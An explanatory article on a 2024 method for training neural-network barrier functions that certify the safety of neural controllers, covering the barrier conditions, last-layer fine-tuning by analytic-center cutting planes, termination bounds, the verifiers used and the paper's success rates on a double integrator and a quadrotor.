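# Mahyar Fazlyab's verification-aided learning of neural barrier functions

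## Stating the safety claim as a barrier function

A barrier function proves that a moving system never enters a forbidden region. It assigns a number to every state, and the sign of that number separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. When a neural network steers the system, a barrier function is hard to construct by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as one. *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* gives a method for training this second network that produces a proof when it succeeds. Shaoru Chen and Lekan Molu, then at Microsoft Research, and Mahyar Fazlyab, then at Johns Hopkins University, presented it at the 2024 American Control Conference.

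Their procedure trains a candidate barrier function for an existing controller, which it leaves unchanged. It then passes the candidate to a verifier, a program that either proves the candidate valid at every state or returns a state where it fails. If the candidate fails, a further search adjusts only the last layer of its network, and under stated conditions that search ends after finitely many steps. The procedure requires an exact statement of what "safe" means and which inequalities imply it.

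### The safety problem

Time runs in discrete steps. The state x is a list of numbers, such as the position and velocity of a vehicle. The dynamics f give the next state, x⁺ = f(x, u), from the current state x and the control input u. The controller π, here a trained neural network, computes the input from the state, u = π(x). Substituting π(x) for u gives the closed loop, x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input. The analysis covers a bounded set of states X, called the workspace, which contains an initial set X₀, where trajectories start, and an unsafe set Xᵤ.

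Chen and colleagues want to show that a trajectory starting in X₀ reaches no state in Xᵤ as long as it stays in X. The claim does not cover a drone once it leaves the workspace X, even if it later returns, because the proof needs every earlier state to lie in X. An unconditional guarantee requires a separate proof that the controller keeps the system in X.

Simulation cannot prove safety, because the initial set usually contains infinitely many states and trajectories have no last step. Computing the set of all reachable states is an alternative, but for nonlinear systems this is computationally demanding and usually only approximate. In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* proposed a way to avoid this computation for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden jumps. Their "barrier certificate" is what later work calls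 a barrier function. The idea resembles Lyapunov's method for proving stability, which shows that an energy-like quantity falls along every trajectory without solving for the trajectories.

### Three inequalities and a short proof

In discrete time, a continuous function B is a barrier function for the closed loop if, for some fixed number γ ≥ 0,

- B(x) > 0 for every x in the unsafe set,
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the initial set,
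- B(x⁺) ≤ γB(x) for every x in the workspace, where x⁺ = f(x, π(x)).

The last line is the step condition. Safety follows by induction. A trajectory that starts in X₀ has B(x₀) ≤ 0. If B(xₖ) ≤ 0 at some state xₖ in the workspace, the step condition gives B(xₖ₊₁) ≤ γB(xₖ) ≤ 0, because γ is not negative. So B stays at or below 0 for as long as the trajectory remains in the workspace, and more precisely B(xₖ) ≤ γᵏB(x₀). Every unsafe state has B > 0, so the trajectory never visits one.

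The step condition is stronger than safety requires. It would be enough for B(x) ≤ 0 always to imply B(x⁺) ≤ 0, with no constraint at states where B is positive. The stronger condition is used because it keeps the set of valid functions convex. With γ fixed, each of the three conditions is linear in B, so any weighted average of two functions that satisfy them also satisfies them. Averaging can violate the weaker implication. For example, if one function goes from −3 to 0 in a step and another goes from 1 to 5, both satisfy the implication, but their average goes from −1 to 2.5 and violates it. Convexity matters because reliable search algorithms exist for convex sets, and the repair of failed candidates depends on one of them.

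Prajna and Jadbabaie faced the same trade-off. For continuous motion, they gave a version that constrains the rate of change of B only at states where B = 0, and a more restrictive, convex version in which B may not rise anywhere. For jumps, their convex version bounds B after the jump by a fixed non-negative multiple of B before it, which is the step condition above. In 2018 Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues noted in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems* that the original non-strict inequality in the B = 0 version for continuous motion is unsound in degenerate cases. For example, if a point moves to the right at constant speed and B = x³, B has zero slope at x = 0 and so passes the test there, even though the point crosses from negative to positive B.

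### What the choice of γ permits

One has to fix γ before searching for B, because a product of two unknowns would not be linear. The choice of γ also affects whether any barrier function exists. An equilibrium, a state where x⁺ = x, gives a quick test because the step condition there becomes (1 − γ)B(x) ≤ 0.

With γ = 0, every state in the workspace, including every unsafe one, must move to a state with B ≤ 0 in one step. Chen and colleagues call this requirement overly conservative, and few controllers could meet it.

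With γ between 0 and 1, B may rise towards zero along a safe trajectory but may not cross it. If γ = 0.9 and B is now −1, the next value can be at most −0.9. Where B is positive, the same inequality forces it to shrink, so any trajectory that stays in the workspace approaches the region where B ≤ 0, even if it begins in the unsafe set. The inequality therefore requires recovery as well as safety, which rules out equilibria in the unsafe set, including those that no trajectory from X₀ comes near.

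Setting γ = 1 means only that B never increases.

With γ above 1, once B is negative along a trajectory, it must keep decreasing without limit. A continuous function on a closed and bounded workspace has a minimum, so every such trajectory must leave the workspace after finitely many steps, and no equilibrium can have B < 0. This suits a vehicle passing through a region but is a poor fit for one that should stop there. A closed loop with one equilibrium at its goal and another, never approached, in the unsafe set can be safe and still have no barrier function for any γ below 1. For γ above 1, B would have to be exactly zero at the goal. A barrier function with a single component gives little room to adapt to such cases, so Chen and colleagues use barrier functions with several components.

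### Several components at once

A vector barrier function has components B₁, …, Bₘ. Its step condition is B(x⁺) ≤ AB(x), taken component by component, where A is an m × m matrix with no negative entries. The bound on each component's next value can therefore depend on the current values of all the components. Every component must be at most 0 on the initial set, and one component, whose index i* is fixed in advance, must be positive on the unsafe set.

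The same induction applies. If every entry of B(xₖ) is at most 0, multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries keeps every entry at most 0, so B(xₖ₊₁) ≤ 0 too. Component i* is positive at every unsafe state, so a trajectory that stays inside the workspace never reaches one.

Sogokon and colleagues introduced this construction for continuous time, where the condition bounds the rate of change of B by AB and only the off-diagonal entries of A have to be non-negative. They began with a looser condition on the unsafe set, which requires at least one component of B to be positive at each unsafe state, but not always the same one. This also proves safety, but the set of functions that satisfy it need not be convex. For example, if one candidate has the values (1, −3) at an unsafe state and another has (−3, 1), each has a positive component, but their average is (−1, −1). Fixing i* avoids this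 problem because both candidates must then be positive in component i*, so their average is too.

The drawback of fixing i* is that the chosen component must be positive on the whole unsafe set by itself. For example, a system on a line might halve its position at each step, with initial set |x| ≤ ½, unsafe set |x| > 1 and workspace [−2, 2]. Under the looser condition, the linear pair (x − 1, −x − 1) works with A equal to half the identity matrix, because the first component is positive on the right-hand part of the unsafe set and the second on the left. With i* fixed, no linear components can work, because a linear function that is positive at both ends of the workspace is also positive in the middle, where the system starts. A richer component such as x² − 1 does work, and a neural network can supply one.

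The matrix also requires choosing m² numbers instead of one. Sogokon and colleagues had no general method for choosing A and advised trying a scalar function first, adding components only if the search failed. Chen and colleagues learn A together with the network during training and then hold it fixed.

### An illustration

An illustrative system, small enough to check by hand, has the dynamics x⁺ = (x₁ + x₂, x₂), with x₁ as position and x₂ as constant velocity. The workspace is [−2, 2]², the initial set has x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 0], and the unsafe set is the part of the workspace with x₁ > 1. The system is safe because x₁ starts at or below 1 and never increases.

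Let B = (x₁ − 1, x₂), let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let i* = 1. The first component of B is positive exactly where x₁ > 1, and both components are at most 0 on the initial set. The step condition holds with equality because B(x⁺) and AB(x) both equal (x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₂), and this completes the proof. The proviso about the workspace applies here too, since a trajectory from (0, −1) passes through (−1, −1) and (−2, −1) and then leaves the workspace.

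No single linear function can do this. Suppose B(x) = px₁ + qx₂ + r. The points (1, x₂) with x₂ between −1 and 0 belong to the initial set, so B ≤ 0 there. They also lie on the edge of the unsafe set, where B > 0 just to the right, so B ≥ 0 by continuity. Hence B = 0 along that whole segment, which forces q = 0 and r = −p. Then B = p(x₁ − 1), and p must be positive for B to be positive on the unsafe set. The state (1, 1) moves to (2, 1), so the step condition requires p ≤ γ · 0, which is false for every γ. The condition applies at (1, 1), even though that state is outside the initial set, because it covers the whole workspace. With two components, the condition holds at (1, 1) because the velocity term in AB(x) allows the position to grow there.

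A polynomial of higher degree would fail at (1, 1) in the same way, because it would have infinitely many zeros on the line x₁ = 1 and would therefore vanish on the entire line. Sogokon and colleagues used this argument for a continuous-time system. Chen and colleagues give an example with the same dynamics matrix but different sets, for which a quadratic scalar function suffices.

Even the illustration has a scalar barrier function with corners, max(0, x₁ − 1, x₂), which satisfies all three conditions with γ = 2. More generally, the maximum of 0 and the components of any vector barrier function is a scalar barrier function, with γ equal to the largest row sum of A. The vector form therefore does not increase the set of systems that can be certified. Its practical advantage is that each component can stay simple and the conditions stay linear in the components.

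### Barrier functions and control barrier functions

A barrier function certifies a given controller, whereas a control barrier function is used when the input is still free, so its condition has to hold for some admissible input at each state. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the discrete-time condition that every state x in the safe set, where h(x) ≥ 0, must have an input u with h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), for 0 < γ ≤ 1.

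*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* requires B(f(x, u)) ≤ γB(x) for at least one u, if we set h = −B and write γ for the paper's 1 − γ. The step condition above instead fixes u = π(x).

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give the continuous-time counterpart in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. At every state in the safe set, the largest rate of change of h that any admissible input can achieve must be at least −α(h(x)), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. They call a set forward invariant if a particular controller keeps the system in it, and control invariant if some choice of inputs would.

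Control barrier functions are usually used in safety filters. At each moment, the filter replaces the nominal controller's input with the closest input that satisfies the condition. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, built controllers of this type for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. When the continuous-time dynamics and the input limits are both linear in the input, finding the closest input is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in real time. Wang and colleagues point out that the discrete-time version is generally nonconvex.

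A barrier function with γ below 1 meets the control barrier condition at safe states in the workspace, since the given controller supplies a suitable input. The converse does not hold, because a control barrier function shows only that safe inputs exist, and a given network may not output them. The 2024 verification-aided method certifies a given network without adding a filter. Fazlyab has also worked on learning control barrier functions, in *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (Manda, Chen and Fazlyab, 2024).

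### Why training and checking may never end

Sum-of-squares programming is an established way to compute barrier functions for polynomial systems. It enforces the required inequalities by requiring certain polynomials to be sums of squares, and hence never negative, and solves for the coefficients by convex optimization. In their survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) note that this approach applies only to polynomial systems and scales poorly with dimension. A typical neural controller is not a polynomial. Neural certificates, which are networks trained to satisfy the conditions of a barrier or Lyapunov function, are not restricted to polynomial systems.

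The conditions must hold at every state, but training uses only a finite sample, so a network can satisfy every inequality at the sampled points and still violate one between them. The verifier therefore searches for the worst state for each inequality. For a vector barrier function with m components, this requires solving 2m + 1 global minimization problems, one for the unsafe set, m for the initial set and m for the step condition. If no minimum is negative, Chen and colleagues accept the candidate as valid. A negative minimum comes with a counterexample, a state at which the candidate violates a condition. Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether the candidate satisfies the conditions.

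Counterexample-guided synthesis alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes a candidate that fits the current sample, and the verifier checks it. If the verifier finds counterexamples, the learner adds them to the sample and tries again. When the candidate is a neural network, this is the train-then-verify loop.

The loop can run forever even if every round is sound. One example is a system that never moves, x⁺ = x, with workspace [0, 3], initial set [0, 1] and unsafe set x > 2. The candidates are B(x) = x − c, with γ = 1, and any c from 1 to 2 is valid. If the learner proposes c = ½, the verifier can return the initial state ⅝, where B is positive. The learner can then move to c = ¾, which fits that state, and the verifier can return 13/16. If the learner next moves to ⅞ and the pattern continues, c approaches 1 without ever reaching it, even though every proposal fits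 all the data so far and every counterexample is genuine.

A verifier that returned the worst violation, x = 1, would end this toy case immediately. Retraining a whole network has no such guarantee. The loss is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent may fail to fit even the enlarged sample, and a network that fixes the old counterexamples can violate a condition at states where the previous network satisfied it. As Chen and colleagues observe, nothing guarantees that each new candidate is closer to a valid one. We also cannot tell from a long run of failures whether the learner keeps missing a valid barrier function or none exists.

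## Repairing a failed candidate by adjusting its last layer

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting only the last layer of a failed candidate and freezing the rest, a step they call fine-tuning. They expect a well-trained candidate to need only a small correction, but this is an empirical guess. A stronger, mathematical reason is that the valid last-layer weights form a convex set, and some methods for searching convex sets provably end.

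### Linear constraints from each state

The barrier network has the form B(x) = Cφ(x) + b, where φ is all the layers before the last, which turn a state x into M numbers called features. The last layer multiplies the features by an m × M matrix C and adds a list b of m offsets to give the m components of B. It has m(M + 1) parameters, written together as W. In the 2024 paper, the last layer has 55 of the 975 parameters in one barrier network and 210 of the 17,110 in the other.

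With φ and the matrix A fixed, φ(x) and φ(x⁺) are just known numbers at any given state x. Writing Cᵢ for row i of C, the barrier conditions at that state become

- Cᵢ*φ(x) + bᵢ* > 0 if x is unsafe,
- Cᵢφ(x) + bᵢ ≤ 0 for every i, if x is an initial state,
- Cᵢφ(x⁺) + bᵢ ≤ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(Cⱼφ(x) + bⱼ) for every i, at any x in the workspace.

All of these are linear in W because A, like γ in the scalar case, stays fixed.

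The target set contains every W that satisfies these inequalities at all states. It is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. However, the workspace has infinitely many states, each with its own inequalities, and no solver can take them all as input. The search therefore uses the localization set, which keeps only the inequalities from a finite sample of states and so always contains the target set. If the localization set is empty, no last layer can make this φ and A work, and Chen and colleagues go back to retraining. Otherwise, a point in it may still violate a condition at a state outside the sample.

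### The learner and the verifier

Multiplying W by a positive number does not affect whether it is valid, so the learner can restrict every entry to lie between −R and R. In each round it proposes the analytic center of the localization set, which is the W that minimizes

−Σ log Bᵢ*(x) over the unsafe samples
−Σ log(−Bᵢ(x)) over the initial samples and all i
−Σ log((AB(x))ᵢ − Bᵢ(x⁺)) over the workspace samples and all i
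−Σ [log(R + Wⱼ) + log(R − Wⱼ)] over all entries of W.

Each logarithm contains the slack of one inequality, the margin by which W satisfies it. As a slack approaches zero, its term grows without limit, which keeps the minimizer away from every boundary. Minimizing the sum is a convex problem and is equivalent to maximizing the product of the slacks.

The verifier then solves the 2m + 1 global minimization problems for the barrier conditions. If it finds violations, the method adds the violating states to the sample and their inequalities to the localization set. The rejected W violates at least one of the new inequalities, so the learner cannot propose it again. Every later candidate satisfies all the inequalities collected before it, so no repair undoes an earlier one.

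### Three rounds on a small system

The following system is an illustration, not one of the paper's experiments. Let x⁺ = 0.5x on the workspace [−2, 2], with initial set [−1, 1] and unsafe set [1.2, 2]. The only feature is x², so B(x) = cx² + b. Let γ = 0.5 and R = 1, which keeps c and b between −1 and 1. The sample starts with the initial state x = 0, which requires b ≤ 0, and the unsafe state x = 2, which requires 4c + b > 0.

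The learner's first candidate is (c, b) ≈ (0.622, −0.519). With m = 1, the verifier solves three minimization problems. Over the unsafe set, B is smallest at x = 1.2, where it is about 0.38, so the unsafe-set condition holds. The step condition also holds, and its smallest slack is about 0.26, at x = 0. The candidate fails at the initial state x = 1, where B is about 0.10 but should be at most 0.

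| Round | c | b | Violation | New inequality | Area of localization set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | −0.519 | B(1) ≈ 0.10 | c + b ≤ 0 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.428 | −0.749 | B(1.2) ≈ −0.13 | 1.44c + b > 0 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.639 | −0.753 | none | none | 0.153 |

The second candidate is negative on the whole initial set, but it overcorrects and is also negative at the unsafe state 1.2. The third is valid and changes sign at x ≈ 1.09, between the initial and unsafe sets.

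The localization set started with an area of 0.875. The first cut removed 57% of it, and the second removed 59% of the rest. After the second cut, the set coincides with the target set, a thin triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, −1) and (0.694, −1), so the third candidate could not fail. Two well-chosen states were enough to enforce infinitely many constraints, though a network with many features will usually need far more states.

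### Why the candidate should be central

Each counterexample gives a linear inequality that excludes the candidate that produced it. The cut therefore removes at least everything on one side of a plane through the candidate, and the target set lies on the other side. The learner cannot choose the plane's direction. If the candidate is near an edge of the localization set, the cut may remove only a small part of the set, but if it is near the middle, the cut removes a large part whatever the direction.

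In one dimension this is bisection, and it would end the earlier loop over candidates B(x) = x − c almost at once. If the learner starts with c between 0 and 3, the counterexample ⅝ narrows the range to between ⅝ and 3. The midpoint, about 1.8, is a valid value of c.

With more unknowns, there are several ways to define the middle. Boyd compares them in *Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods*, lecture slides for a Stanford course. A cut through the center of gravity leaves at most 63% of the volume in any dimension, but finding that point is harder than solving the original problem. A cut through the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/n of the volume, where n is the number of unknowns.

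Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, had already proved that a search of this kind ends. They looked for control Lyapunov functions, whose value some input can always decrease until the system settles at its goal. Their candidates were weighted sums of fixed functions such as monomials. At each counterexample, an existing controller supplied one input, which made the constraint linear in the weights. On a four-dimensional cart system, the search took 60 rounds. The extended version, *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018), uses the ellipsoid center and bounds the number of rounds in proportion to n², where n is the number of weights, if the search stops once the remaining volume is negligible.

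The analytic center has no comparable guarantee for a single round. It also depends on how the inequalities are written, not only on the set they describe. Repeating an inequality adds another logarithm and pushes the center away from that inequality's boundary without changing the set. As *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* points out, any interior point can be the analytic center under some description of the set. This could matter for fine-tuning, because a large initial sample may contain many states that impose nearly the same constraint.

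The choice of center comes from an earlier paper on stability, *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020), by Chen, Fazlyab, Manfred Morari, George Pappas and Victor Preciado. They developed the search that the 2024 paper applies to barrier functions. They were searching for a matrix that had to be positive definite, and they chose the analytic center because it can handle such constraints. The barrier constraints are all linear, so that reason doesn't apply, but the analytic center still takes little computation. In a 20-variable example in *Analytic Center Cutting-Plane Method* (2008), Boyd, Vandenberghe and Skaf needed about ten steps of Newton's method per round.

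### A bound on the number of rounds

Theorem 3 of the 2024 paper guarantees that if the target set contains a ball of radius ε > 0, the search terminates with a valid W in O((m(M + 1))²/ε²) rounds. The ball has as many dimensions as W has entries, so the weights at its center stay valid under any change smaller than ε.

Chen and colleagues take the bound directly from Ye's *Complexity analysis of the analytic center cutting plane method that uses multiple cuts* (1997). They need a result for multiple cuts because the verifier can return several counterexamples in one round. Ye's analysis places the cuts through the center, but a counterexample's inequality usually cuts deeper.

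Boyd and colleagues prove that the search must end in the simpler case of one cut per round. The n unknowns lie in a box with sides of length 1, and the target set contains a ball of radius r. Valid cuts never remove any of the target set, so the ball remains after k rounds. At its center every inequality has a slack of at least r, so the minimum of the sum of negative logarithms is at most (2n + k) log(1/r), which grows linearly with k. But each new cut passes through the previous minimizer, where its slack is zero, and this forces the minimum up. Boyd and colleagues show that the minimum eventually grows roughly like (k/2) log(k/n²), which is faster than linear. It would therefore exceed the upper bound at some finite k, so the search must succeed before then.

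In the small example, W has two entries and the largest ball inside the target triangle has radius ε ≈ 0.104. The expression in Theorem 3 is therefore 4/0.104², or about 370, while the search took three rounds. The O notation omits a constant, so 370 is not an upper limit on the number of rounds. The explicit bound at the end of Boyd and colleagues' proof is about 3.8 million rounds for a box and ball of these proportions. The ellipsoid center has a much tighter guarantee here. With two unknowns, each cut at least halves the area, which starts at 0.875 and cannot fall below 0.153, so the third candidate would have to succeed.

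For the paper's two networks, (m(M + 1))² is 3,025 and 44,100. If ε were 0.1, the expression would be about 300,000 and 4.4 million. These numbers are far too large to help plan a computation, but the theorem is useful because it guarantees that the search will end if the theorem's assumptions hold.

The radius ε is also meaningful only relative to the size of the box. If R is ten times larger, the part of the target set inside the box is ten times larger in every direction, and ε grows by the same factor. The expression falls by a factor of 100, but the search goes through the same rounds with every candidate scaled up. The hidden constant must therefore depend on R.

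### What the guarantee assumes

According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, fine-tuning will find a valid barrier function in finitely many iterations if one exists. The theorem, however, covers only barrier functions that the trained φ and A can express. For example, x² in the small system could be replaced with max(0, −x), a typical neural-network feature that is zero at every positive state. B would then equal b at both x = 1, where it must not be positive, and x = 1.2, where it must be. No last layer can satisfy both conditions, even though the system is safe and x² gives a valid barrier function. The search ends quickly because the samples x = 0 and x = 2 already contradict each other, but this proves only that max(0, −x) cannot give a valid barrier function.

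The theorem also requires the target set to contain a ball. Suppose the small system starts at rest, so that the initial set is {0}, and let γ = 2. The function B(x) = x² is valid. At x = 0, the initial condition requires b ≤ 0 and the step condition requires b ≥ 0, so every valid choice has b = 0. The target set is therefore a line segment, which contains no ball. Once the sample includes both conditions, the learner must take the logarithms of b and −b, at least one of which is always undefined, so it can no longer propose a candidate even though a valid one exists. It would therefore be wrong to treat a solver's failure to find an analytic center as proof that the target set is empty.

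If the target set is empty, the search proves this only if its finite sample happens to produce contradictory inequalities, and Theorem 3 does not bound how long that takes. In the Lyapunov paper, Chen and colleagues state that they have no termination guarantee in this case. The 2024 algorithm also lacks one, and its loop has no limit on the number of rounds.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan close this gap by choosing a small radius δ and stopping the search once the largest ellipsoid inside the localization set has less volume than a ball of radius δ. The ellipsoid's volume shrinks to at most 8/9 of its previous value in each round, so the search ends after a number of rounds proportional to n, whether or not a solution exists. If the search fails, no solution has a margin of δ around it in every direction, though a thinner set of solutions may still exist.

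### Rounds and running time

A bound on the number of rounds is a poor guide to running time, because each round includes a call to the verifier. The Lyapunov paper shows how large the difference can be. Its first example is a two-dimensional linear system under model predictive control, which computes each input by optimizing over a short horizon. The closed loop follows a different linear rule in each of 211 regions. The paper tests three classes of Lyapunov function: quadratic functions of the current state, of the current and next states, and of the current and next two states.

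For the first two classes, the search proved that no valid function exists, in 4 rounds (1.7 seconds) and 7 rounds (28 seconds). It can therefore detect an empty target set in practice, though it isn't guaranteed to. In the third class, it found a valid function after 14 rounds and about 4,380 seconds. A standard method based on linear matrix inequalities, which are convex constraints on matrices, needed 39 seconds for the same system. However, the standard method could use discontinuous functions, a less restrictive class, so the difference in time may not come from the algorithms alone.

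A repeat of the third search used a different encoding of the same closed loop, with 64 yes-or-no variables for the controller instead of 211 for the dynamics. It took 20 rounds instead of 14, but only 369 seconds. On a four-dimensional system, the standard method's solver failed to find a solution, while the search found a valid Lyapunov function in 9 rounds and 681 seconds.

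## Running the full training loop and judging the results

The full loop trains the barrier network, checks it, fine-tunes it if the check fails, and retrains it if fine-tuning doesn't fix it. The loop ends when the network is proved to be a barrier function, or after a set number of rounds without a certificate. Ending without a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe, and a run with a different random seed may still produce one.

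### Training the first candidate

The loop starts by drawing random states from the initial set, the unsafe set and the workspace. Gradient descent then adjusts φ, C, b and A together to minimize the sum of three averages:

- over the initial samples, Σᵢ max(0, Bᵢ(x))
- over the unsafe samples, max(0, −B₁(x))
- over the workspace samples, Σᵢ max(0, Bᵢ(x⁺) − (AB(x))ᵢ).

The function max(0, z) is called a ReLU, and the neurons of both networks also compute it. Each term is zero where a sample satisfies its condition and otherwise equals the size of the violation. In the three-round example above, the first candidate has B(0) ≈ −0.52 and B(1) ≈ 0.10, so the first average, taken over those two initial samples, is about 0.05. The entries of A must stay non-negative, so each update resets any negative entry to zero.

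A low loss is weak evidence that a candidate is nearly valid. Multiplying C and b by 0.001 cuts the loss by a factor of 1,000 without changing which conditions hold. In the extreme case, B = 0 everywhere has zero loss. It also passes the acceptance test as Chen and colleagues print it, which requires only that no minimum be negative. But it proves nothing, because B must be strictly positive on the unsafe set. The test should therefore require the minimum over the unsafe set to exceed a small positive margin, which also gives some protection against rounding errors in the verifier.

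### Searching for violations cheaply

Running the verifier takes a lot of computation, so the loop first looks for violations by gradient search. It takes a batch of states, moves each in the direction that makes the violation worse, and pulls back any state that leaves the set being tested. The loop runs the verifier only if this search finds no violation, since the search may miss one and only the verifier can confirm that none exists.

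Chen and colleagues run this search on each newly trained network and in every round of fine-tuning. The shortcut preserves the guarantee that fine-tuning terminates, because any genuine counterexample gives a valid cut, whichever method finds it.

When a trained network fails, the loop fine-tunes its last layer as described above. This inner fine-tuning search can run for any number of rounds, so the cap on the outer loop does not bound the running time. The experiments used a separate time limit to bound it.

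### Retraining after a failed repair

If fine-tuning finds no valid last layer, the loop adds counterexamples to the training data. Each verifier call returns at most one counterexample for each of its 2m + 1 minimization problems, or at most 11 for the smaller barrier network in the paper and 21 for the larger. To get more, the loop samples states around each counterexample, runs the gradient search from them and adds the resulting states as well. Extra samples cannot lead to a false proof, because acceptance still depends on the verifier.

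Retraining can start from the old weights or from a fresh initialization. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that starting from the old weights can hurt performance on new data. They trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. It reached 74.4% accuracy on held-out images, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on all the data from a fresh start, although both fitted the training data equally well. The problem is more serious for a barrier network, because it has to satisfy its conditions at every state, including those it never saw in training.

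Ash and Adams's remedy, shrink-and-perturb, replaces each old weight w with λw + σw̃, where λ shrinks the old weight towards zero and σ scales w̃, the corresponding weight of a newly initialized network. Setting λ = 1 and σ = 0 keeps the old network, while λ = 0 and σ = 1 starts afresh. In a ReLU network without offsets, shrinking every weight only multiplies the output by a positive number, so the signs of B do not change. They also found that when a network continues from its old weights, new data produce much larger gradients than old data, and that shrink-and-perturb evens them out.

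It is unclear how much shrink-and-perturb helps with barrier functions. Both variants in the 2024 experiments use it with the same settings, so comparing them doesn't show its effect. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) compared shrink-and-perturb with another way of reusing old weights and found that the better choice depended on the task.

### How the two verifiers reach an answer

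The experiments use two complete verifiers. Both use the fact that a ReLU network is linear once we know which neurons are on (z ≥ 0) and which are off. The step condition evaluates the controller once and the barrier network twice, at x and at x⁺. This gives totals of 135 and 696 ReLUs in the paper's two examples, too many to try every on-off pattern.

The first verifier uses mixed-integer programming, which optimizes over ordinary numbers and yes-or-no variables together. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, begin by bounding the input z of each neuron. If the bounds show that a neuron is always on or always off, it needs no yes-or-no variable. Suppose instead that z lies between −1 and 3. The output y = max(0, z) then satisfies

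y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 3a, y ≤ z + (1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The encoding is exact, and *SART* (2026) still builds on it. A solver first lets some of the a's take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the minimum. It then fixes them one by one until the bound meets the value at an actual state.

The second verifier, α,β-CROWN, starts with looser bounds that a graphics processor can compute quickly. It bounds the same neuron's ReLU between two lines, ¾(z + 1) above and αz below, where α is an adjustable slope between 0 and 1. Passing such lines back through the network gives a linear lower bound on the quantity being checked, and this bound is easy to minimize over a box of states. If the minimum is positive, the condition holds throughout the box.

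The bound may also be negative only because the lines are loose. At z = 0, for example, the upper line gives 0.75 where the true output is 0. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and bounds each again. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed how to include these splits in the fast bounds through extra adjustable numbers, the β in the tool's name. Splitting eventually settles every case, because no looseness remains once every neuron is fixed as on or off.

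With a time limit, however, even a complete verifier leaves some queries undecided, as Tjeng and colleagues note. The α,β-CROWN release that Chen and colleagues used was also slow to find counterexamples, which matters in a loop that trains on them. The tool has developed since, and it placed first of seven in the competition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

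### The two test systems

Chen and colleagues took both test systems and their ReLU controllers from *ReachLipBnB*, an earlier study of reachable sets by Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022). The controllers were trained there to imitate model predictive control. Both systems have dynamics that are linear in the state and the input, so all the nonlinearity comes from the neural networks.

The double integrator, whose state is a position and a velocity, starts with position between 2.5 and 2.8 and velocity between −0.5 and 0. The unsafe set has position between 1.5 and 1.8 and velocity between −0.25 and 0. It excludes those positions only at those velocities, so a state with position 1.6 and velocity −0.6 is allowed.

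The quadrotor's state has three positions and three velocities, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. In the initial set, the positions vary by 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, and each velocity varies by 0.0002. This set fills only about 10⁻¹⁶ of the volume of the workspace, whose sides are 1 for positions and 2 for velocities. A certificate for it does not cover a drone that starts at a forward velocity of 0.94 instead of 0.95.

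The safety claim for the quadrotor is also undemanding. The drone starts near 4.7 on the first axis and moves away from the unsafe set, which lies between 4.4 and 4.45. To enter that set, it would have to turn around, fly back and then regain a forward velocity of at least 0.95. Finding a barrier function can still be hard because the step condition must hold over the whole workspace.

Any proof covers only the model, so it doesn't account for wind, delays or sensor errors unless the model includes them. It also applies only at the model's time steps, not between them. At the velocities in the unsafe set, the quadrotor moves 0.095 to 0.1 along the first axis in one step, about twice the set's width in that direction, so it could cross the set between two steps without contradicting the certificate.

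### Reading the success rates

For each system and verifier, Chen and colleagues ran the loop eight times with fine-tuning and eight times without it. Each run used a different random seed (the number that fixes its random choices) and had a two-hour limit. A run succeeded if it produced a proved barrier function within that time.

| System | Verifier | With fine-tuning | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
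| Double integrator | Mixed-integer | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.62 |
| Double integrator | α,β-CROWN | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.28 |
| Quadrotor | Mixed-integer | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | no difference |
| Quadrotor | α,β-CROWN | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.04 |

The p-values come from two-sided Fisher exact tests on the paper's counts and do not appear in the paper itself. Each is the probability of a result at least as uneven as the observed one if fine-tuning made no difference. Only the last row's p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is above the stricter threshold of about 0.017 that a standard correction for three tests requires.

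The rows give stronger evidence when combined. An exact test across all the settings, comparing runs only within the same setting, gives p ≈ 0.008, so fine-tuning probably helped on these two systems, though the size of the benefit is very uncertain. These tests treat all runs as independent. If both variants used the same eight seeds, a paired test would suit the data better, but it would require the outcome for each seed.

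The two double-integrator rows are not a fair comparison of the verifiers, because the workspaces differ. With mixed-integer programming, the workspace was the square from −3 to 3 in each dimension. For α,β-CROWN, Chen and colleagues cut it to about a seventh of that area so that the loop could find barrier functions at all. The smaller workspace makes the step condition easier to satisfy, but the certificate stops applying sooner if a trajectory moves outwards.

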